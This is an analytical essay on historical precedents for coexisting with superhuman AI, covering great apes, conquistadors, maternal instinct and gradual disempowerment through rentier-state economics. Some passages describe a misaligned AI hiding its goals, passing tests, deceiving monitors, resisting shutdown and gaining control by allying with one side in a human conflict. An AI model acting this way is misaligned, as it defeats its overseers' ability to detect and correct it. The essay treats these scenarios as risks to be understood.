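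Both conditions would fail for a misaligned superintelligence, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve. It would have reason to hide those goals, since people who discovered them would change them or shut it down. It could behave well during tests and might deceive several monitoring systems at once. If it then gained enough power to prevent a shutdown, people could not investigate the accident and write better rules. Makrehchi acknowledges that AI agents able to plan, act and coordinate could be a break with the past. One of his tests for such a break is whether harm grows faster than oversight can reduce it, but a system that hid its goals might cause little visible harm until it was too late to respond.

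Weaker AI systems will probably misbehave first, and developers can learn from this as NORAD learned from false alarms. But a weak system that tries to escape control and fails may not show what a stronger one would do if it expected to succeed. Developers would have to get the stronger one right the first time they faced that situation.

A well-aligned superintelligence could preserve both conditions. Its plans would not work against its overseers, and it would let them correct it. It might also report its own faults and find dangerous flaws in other technologies before anyone was hurt, which would make mistakes easier to correct than they are in aviation. But a misaligned system hiding its goals could pass the same tests as an aligned one, so people would need some other way to tell the two apart before giving either much power.

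## Is there any precedent for living beside something more intelligent?

No technology has yet surpassed the intelligence of the people overseeing it, so writers who expect AI to do so have looked for a precedent in biology. Most choose the rise of humans.

The idea of living beside a more intelligent machine is about as old as the computer. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, quotes Alan Turing's 1951 warning that even if people could control such a machine by switching it off when necessary, they would still feel "greatly humbled" as a species. In 1965 his wartime colleague, the mathematician I. J. Good, described an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses anyone at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design even better machines, and human intelligence "would be left far behind". Good thought human survival depended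 on building one early. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), he had written that the result might be utopia or extermination, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge said that Good's machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. The only analogy he could offer for what would follow was the rise of humankind. Other animals mostly adapt at the pace of natural selection, while people can try out possibilities in their heads and solve many problems thousands of times faster. A machine that thought much faster still might leave people behind in the same way.

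The computer scientist Stuart Russell calls the problem of living beside something more intelligent the "gorilla problem". Campanella (2024) explains in *Which AI Risks Matter?* that the ancestors of today's gorillas gave rise to the human lineage by chance around ten million years ago. Gorillas now survive only where people leave them room to live.

### The second-species argument

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo gave the most careful version, which he called the "second species" argument. With the historical claim it relies on placed first, it runs:

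1. Humans dominate other species because of their intelligence.
2. People will build AIs that are much more intelligent than humans.
3. Those AIs will be autonomous agents that pursue large-scale goals.
4. Their goals will conflict with what people want.
5. The AIs will be able to take control of humanity's future.
6. So people will lose control of their future, as other apes lost control of theirs.

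Ngo defended a cautious form, that all this has a significant chance of happening unless people make a concerted effort to prevent it. He was most confident that people will build such AIs and least confident that the AIs will be agents with large-scale goals. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith likes the comparison with a second species as a quick way to explain the worry, but calls it "very far from airtight logic".

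### Intelligence or culture?

In *Superintelligence*, a short answer to the website Edge's question about what will change everything, Bostrom (2009) wrote that humans owe their position to their brains, not to strong muscles or sharp teeth.

But people had those brains for a long time before they dominated much. *Homo sapiens* appeared about 300,000 years ago but was still rare when farming began. Since then, brains have changed little, while knowledge has grown enormously.

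A clever person can do surprisingly little without the knowledge that earlier generations accumulated. *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), by the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, describes European explorers who starved in places where local people fed themselves easily. In 1861 Robert Burke and William Wills ran short of food in the Australian interior and began eating nardoo, a fern that the local Yandruwandha people ate after preparing it in a way that made it safe. The explorers skipped some of the steps, grew weaker however much they ate, and died.

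In 2007 the psychologist Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to about a hundred chimpanzees and a hundred two-year-old children. The children did about as well as the chimpanzees on tests of space, quantity and cause, but were much better at learning from a demonstration. This suggests that people became powerful largely because they learn from one another and pass on improvements. Intelligence without that ability seems to bring little power, since chimpanzees are cleverer than rats but far less numerous.

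This weakens the first premise but only slightly weakens the argument. AI models learn from a large part of everything people have written, so they start with human culture. Bostrom pointed out that each new copy of an artificial mind could also start with everything its predecessors had learned, whereas every child has to begin again. AIs that pooled their discoveries would have a faster version of the process that made humans dominant. The importance of culture does make it less plausible that a single brilliant machine could take over by thought alone. It would still need mines, factories and power stations, which people currently run.

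### Is "smarter than humans" a meaningful idea?

Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, argues in "The Myth of a Superhuman AI" (2017) that intelligence has no single scale, so "smarter than humans" means nothing. Nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus by intelligence. A squirrel can remember where it put several thousand acorns, which no person could do. Kelly also thinks that every design involves trade-offs, so one machine will never beat people at everything. He notes that two centuries after the Industrial Revolution, no single machine can beat an average person at every physical feat.

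Kelly is right that there is no single scale of intelligence, but AI could exceed human intelligence without one. Suppose a person scores 5, 7 and 4 on three skills and a machine scores 9, 8 and 6. The machine ranks higher whatever weight each skill gets. If it scored 9, 8 and 3, the ranking would depend on how much the third skill mattered. So Kelly's objection weakens as the list of things people do better gets shorter, and it would fail if the list were empty.

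Trade-offs don't justify the objection either. They may prevent a general machine from beating every specialised one, but it only has to beat people, who have trade-offs of their own because a human brain has to run on about 20 watts and fit through a birth canal.

Evidence since 2017 has also weakened Kelly's case. The strongest AI systems each did one thing then, but a single model can now prove theorems, write software and decipher old letters. Kelly found no evidence that AI's performance was growing exponentially, but METR's time horizons have grown exponentially since 2019, at least on tasks that a computer can score.

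Only the exceptions still support his objection. Models still do worse than people at much ordinary office work, and a machine could lead on nearly every measured task while lacking something nobody had thought to measure. The second-species argument depends on the skills people use to stay in charge, such as planning, persuading, organising and engineering. It would apply to a machine that excelled at those skills even if it wrote bad poetry, but not to one that excelled only at mathematics.

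### Would AI have aims of its own?

Ngo thinks human success required both intelligence and a "relentless drive to survive and thrive". A highly intelligent system without any drives might not be a rival to people. Ngo admits that his arguments about AI's goals may rely too much on imagining AI as human.

Humans got their drives from natural selection, and AI gets whatever its training produces. Stuart Russell (2019) wrote in The New York Times that machines have no objectives of their own, so people supply them. But a more intelligent machine is more likely to achieve whatever objective it has, including one that people specified badly.

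Training may also produce a goal that nobody specified. Evolution favoured people who left descendants, but people mostly acquired a desire for sex and a fondness for children, and later invented contraception. Similarly, an AI might learn to pursue something that merely coincided with success during training. Developers also have commercial reasons to train for persistence, because customers want agents that can finish long projects without supervision.

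The comparison with apes is weakest in its two premises about goals. Developers design an AI, choose what it learns, test it and keep the power to retrain it, whereas apes did none of this with the first humans. Humans also evolved over millions of years while competing with other animals for food and territory, but developers keep the versions of a model that do what people want.

Developing AI is more like breeding dogs than like the origin of a rival species. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev began breeding silver foxes, choosing only the tamest in each generation. Within about ten generations, some of the foxes wagged their tails and whined for human attention. Selection worked because a fox could not understand the experiment and act tame to pass, which a sufficiently intelligent AI could do.

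The computer scientist Vincent Conitzer asked what would have happened if ants had been able to shape humans to serve ants. He wrote imaginary memoirs of such people, one of whom abandons the bridge he is building for his colony so he can spear an anteater. Conitzer found no version that seemed completely satisfactory from the ants' point of view. People are better placed than the ants because they can tell AI what they want in words it can already understand, but AI could understand what people want without wanting it too.

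Whether AI will have goals that conflict with human goals therefore depends mostly on how well developers do their work, and natural history offers little evidence about that. It can show what tends to happen to the weaker party if developers fail.

### Apes, Neanderthals and livestock

Every species of great ape except humans is endangered or critically endangered. People cleared the apes' forests for farms and timber, hunted them for meat and spread diseases to them, but rarely set out to exterminate them. An AI likewise could harm people without hating them, by taking the land and energy they need.

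Mountain gorillas are an encouraging exception. Their population in the Virunga mountains grew from about 250 in the early 1980s to 604 in 2015–16 because people patrolled the forests, treated sick animals and earned money from tourists. The gorillas did nothing differently, and they remain vulnerable because their survival still depends on enough people wanting it.

Neanderthals were much closer to modern humans in ability, and their brains were at least as large. They disappeared about 40,000 years ago, within several thousand years of modern humans' spread through Europe. Competition may have been the cause, but researchers have also proposed climate change, disease, and absorption through interbreeding, which left most people outside Africa with about 2 percent Neanderthal DNA. In 2019 Krist Vaesen and colleagues simulated small Neanderthal populations and found that inbreeding and bad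 luck could have wiped them out without any competition. With so many possible causes, and no clear evidence that Neanderthals were less intelligent, their fate gives the second-species argument little support.

Judged only by their numbers, domesticated animals have done extremely well. More than 20 billion chickens and about 1.5 billion cattle are alive today, while the aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, died out in 1627. But people decide where domesticated animals live, whether they breed and when they die. Vinge had such cases in mind when he wrote that extinction might not be the most frightening possibility.

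Cattle are numerous because people want meat and milk, and horses declined in number once engines could do their work. A superintelligence that could do everything people do would have no such use for people. Dogs and cats are better off because many owners like them, but their owners still decide when they get medical care.

Some writers have turned to the history of empires because conquered people, unlike the animals in these examples, could try to complain, sign treaties or start political parties.

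### The Spanish and Portuguese conquests

*Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) compares three early sixteenth-century campaigns in which small forces took control of far larger places.

| Commander | European troops | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hernán Cortés | about 500 on landing in 1519 | took the Aztec capital in 1521 |
| Francisco Pizarro | 168 in 1532 | took the Inca emperor hostage and then the capital; Spanish control was complete by 1572 |
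| Afonso de Albuquerque | usually about 1,000 | held strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513 |

The invaders had better weapons, but Kokotajlo doubts that weapons were enough. He thinks 500 local warriors would not have conquered Mexico if Cortés had given them all his equipment, trained them and left. He credits the Europeans' skill in strategy and diplomacy, which came from earlier conquests, and concludes that an AI might take over with only a modest lead and few resources of its own. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight.

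Disease is the main rival explanation. Smallpox reached the Aztec capital in 1520, after its people had driven Cortés out but before he returned. EBSCO's *Smallpox Kills Thousands of Indigenous Americans* says the epidemic helped break Aztec resistance. In Peru, an epidemic, probably also smallpox, killed the emperor before Pizarro arrived and set off a civil war between his sons. After readers raised this point, Kokotajlo limited his conclusion to "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew the limit after reading three long histories. His best evidence is that Afonso succeeded without a plague, but Afonso seized ports, which is much easier than ruling an empire. In most of tropical Africa, disease killed the Europeans instead, and they conquered little of the interior until the late nineteenth century.

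The historian Matthew Restall emphasises the role of local allies. According to Publishers Weekly's review of his book *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war among native peoples. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés had about 1,000 Spaniards and at least 80,000 local warriors for the final assault, so Spaniards made up little more than 1 percent of his army. Restall also rejects the idea that the Aztecs lost because Cortés was more cunning. ICT News reports that he blames disease, political rivalries and Spanish steel.

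Restall's account undermines Kokotajlo's explanation but is compatible with his warning. The Tlaxcalans and others had good reason to join Cortés, since they wanted to free themselves from the Aztecs. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies and ruled the whole region. An AI, or a group of people with a powerful one, might similarly gain control by helping one side in a conflict between humans.

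The conquests are a poor precedent for living beside something more intelligent, because Spaniards and Aztecs were equally intelligent. They do show that greater numbers may not protect people who are divided. *Cortés, AI Risk, and the Dynamics of Competing Conquerors*, which also uses the comparison, acknowledges that it assumes alignment has failed and that several AIs are competing.

### Mothers and infants

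In 2025, Geoffrey Hinton said that the only example he knew of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one was a baby controlling its mother. He suggested that developers try to give AI something like maternal instincts.

The example of a mother and her baby does show that a capable mind can put a helpless one first. A crying baby can get an exhausted adout of bed several times a night. But the baby did not create the instinct to care for it. Mothers who cared for their infants left more descendants, and evolution had millions of years and countless failures in which to strengthen the instinct. Developers trying to give AI a similar instinct might not have that much time or be able to fail that often.

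Even a strong instinct can respond to the wrong thing. Reed warblers will feed a cuckoo chick that has pushed their own eggs out of the nest and grown much larger than they are, because it begs in the right way. An AI with a drive to care for people might similarly pursue something that only resembles human welfare, such as cheerful survey answers.

A baby also controls much less than Hinton's description implies. Its mother responds to its needs, but she decides what it eats, when it sleeps and whether it has injections it doesn't want. Most parents give up this authority as their child becomes more capable, whereas people might never catch up with a superintelligence. Successful maternal AI would therefore keep people safe, but the coexistence pattern also requires them to keep control.

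*Are We Their Chimps?*, an online essay that cites Hinton's comparison, argues that AI would come to care about humans without special training. According to the essay, an AI with enough knowledge would see humans as its precursors and identify with them, somewhat as people identify with chimpanzees. However, chimpanzees are endangered even though people feel a kinship with them.

### States, companies and markets

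People have lived for centuries with institutions that outperform any individual. No one person knows how to make a cup of coffee from nothing, but through a market, growers, shippers, roasters and cafés supply it every morning. A government can count a population and run an army, and a large company can design an aircraft.

In "Large AI Models Are Cultural and Social Technologies" (2025), Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans put AI in this group. They argue that a large model is less like an intelligent agent than like a library, a market or a bureaucracy. A language model condenses what millions of people have written, much as a market price condenses what millions of buyers and sellers know into one number. On this view, people should expect the kinds of trouble that print and bureaucracy brought, and should build new institutions to deal with it.

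This is quite a good description of a model that summarises human knowledge, but a less apt one of AI agents that carry out projects, or of a model that proves theorems no mathematician could. The comparison is still useful because states and companies also act, and people have a long record of trying to control them.

Governments and companies have a mixed record. In the early nineteenth century the East India Company, a private business, had an army of about 200,000 men and ruled much of India. States have organised slavery and genocide. But many countries have made their governments and companies serve ordinary people fairly well, through elections, courts, unions and competition.

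Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, ask why this worked and whether it would go on working. Their argument can be set out as follows:

1. Economies, cultures and states mostly serve human interests, though nothing guarantees it.
2. People keep them that way partly by deliberate choices, such as voting, striking and deciding what to buy.
3. The systems also need human workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and willing.
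4. AI that did this work better or more cheaply would remove the need, and would weaken people's deliberate choices too, since a strike has no force if the employer can manage without the strikers.
5. Trouble in one system would spread to the others. Companies that profited from replacing people, for example, could use the money to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or affect what happens, perhaps permanently.

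In this argument, each AI system could do just what its owner asked, while competition pushed every owner to rely on people less. AI need not rebel or have goals of its own, so the argument avoids the premises Ngo was least sure of in the second-species argument.

In the mild outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people might be rich but have little influence. In the severe one, AI-run businesses might outbid people for land and energy until people could not afford necessities, or people might live like farmed cattle, with food and shelter but no understanding of the system that provided them. Sharing the profits of AI through the state could help with income, but people would then rely on a government that no longer needed them.

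An obvious difficulty with the third step is that rulers needed peasants, serfs and slaves for thousands of years and mostly treated them badly. Kulveit and colleagues accept that human institutions have done abhorrent things, but say that systems which failed to meet basic human needs eventually collapsed. The need for people seems to have set a minimum standard of treatment that rulers could not go below for long. Better treatment took organisation and political struggle, as the nineteenth-century factory laws did.

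### The test of oil states

Some governments already get much of their money without relying on their citizens' work, and most of them get it from oil. Political scientists call them rentier states. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, these governments should be less answerable to their people.

Ross's review, *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013), found robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer and increases some kinds of corruption. But oil-rich dictatorships might have become dictatorships without oil. Haber and Menaldo (2008), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore compared each country with itself as its dependence on oil and minerals rose and fell. They found no sign that dependence undermined democracy. NYU DRI's *An oil purse is a curse, of course?* (2010) summarises another study, which suggests that causation runs the other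 way, with conflict and poor institutions holding back other industries and leaving a country dependent on its resources.

Andersen and Ross reexamined Haber and Menaldo's data, which start in 1800, and concluded that Haber and Menaldo might be right about the period before the 1970s. Until then, foreign companies took most of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments took over those profits during the 1970s, and since about 1980 oil wealth has clearly hindered transitions to democracy. This fits the theory well, because oil money should affect a government only once it receives the money. But the finding rests on a few decades and a limited number of countries.

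The Intelligence Curse, a series of essays that applies this research to AI, lists Norway as a rentier state, yet Norway is one of the world's most democratic countries. It was already a democracy when it found oil in 1969. It puts its oil revenue into a fund and aims to spend only about 3 percent of the fund a year, so its government still depends on taxing people who work. Norway therefore shows that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but not that they would survive if the government stopped needing its citizens' work altogether.

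Qatar comes closer to that situation. Its citizens pay no income tax and get free health care and schooling, but they cannot vote the emir out. Foreigners do most of the work and have fewer rights than citizens, although the country could not function without them. Labour seems to give people influence only if they are hard to replace, and an employer in Qatar can usually hire someone else from abroad. AI could make workers everywhere just as easy to replace.

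The comparison with oil states probably understates the possible change, since even the richest emir needs human soldiers, police and clerks, any of whom may refuse an order. On the other hand, most oil states had weak or no democratic institutions before the money arrived, while democracies that adopt AI will start with far stronger ones.

### Would people let it happen?

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, thinks that accounts like *Gradual Disempowerment* leave out the public. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that the feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, and that society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition. Real societies argue, organise, strike and change course. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

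Kulveit and colleagues consider whether people would notice and resist. They reply that competition would punish any firm or country that held back, and that people would be trying to use each system against pressures already at work in the others. This suggests resistance would be difficult, but they give no good reason to expect so little of it. British workers lost to the troops in 1812 but still won shorter hours and the right to strike later in the century.

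Those workers won partly because employers could not run factories without them. Resistance to AI would likewise have the best chance while firms and governments still needed people. Jedlička thinks it may well come that early. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people's expectations of superintelligence could cause before any such system exists, much as a rumour can ruin a sound bank if enough customers believe it. Such an upheaval could produce good laws, or a panic that made rival governments hurry to build superintelligence first.
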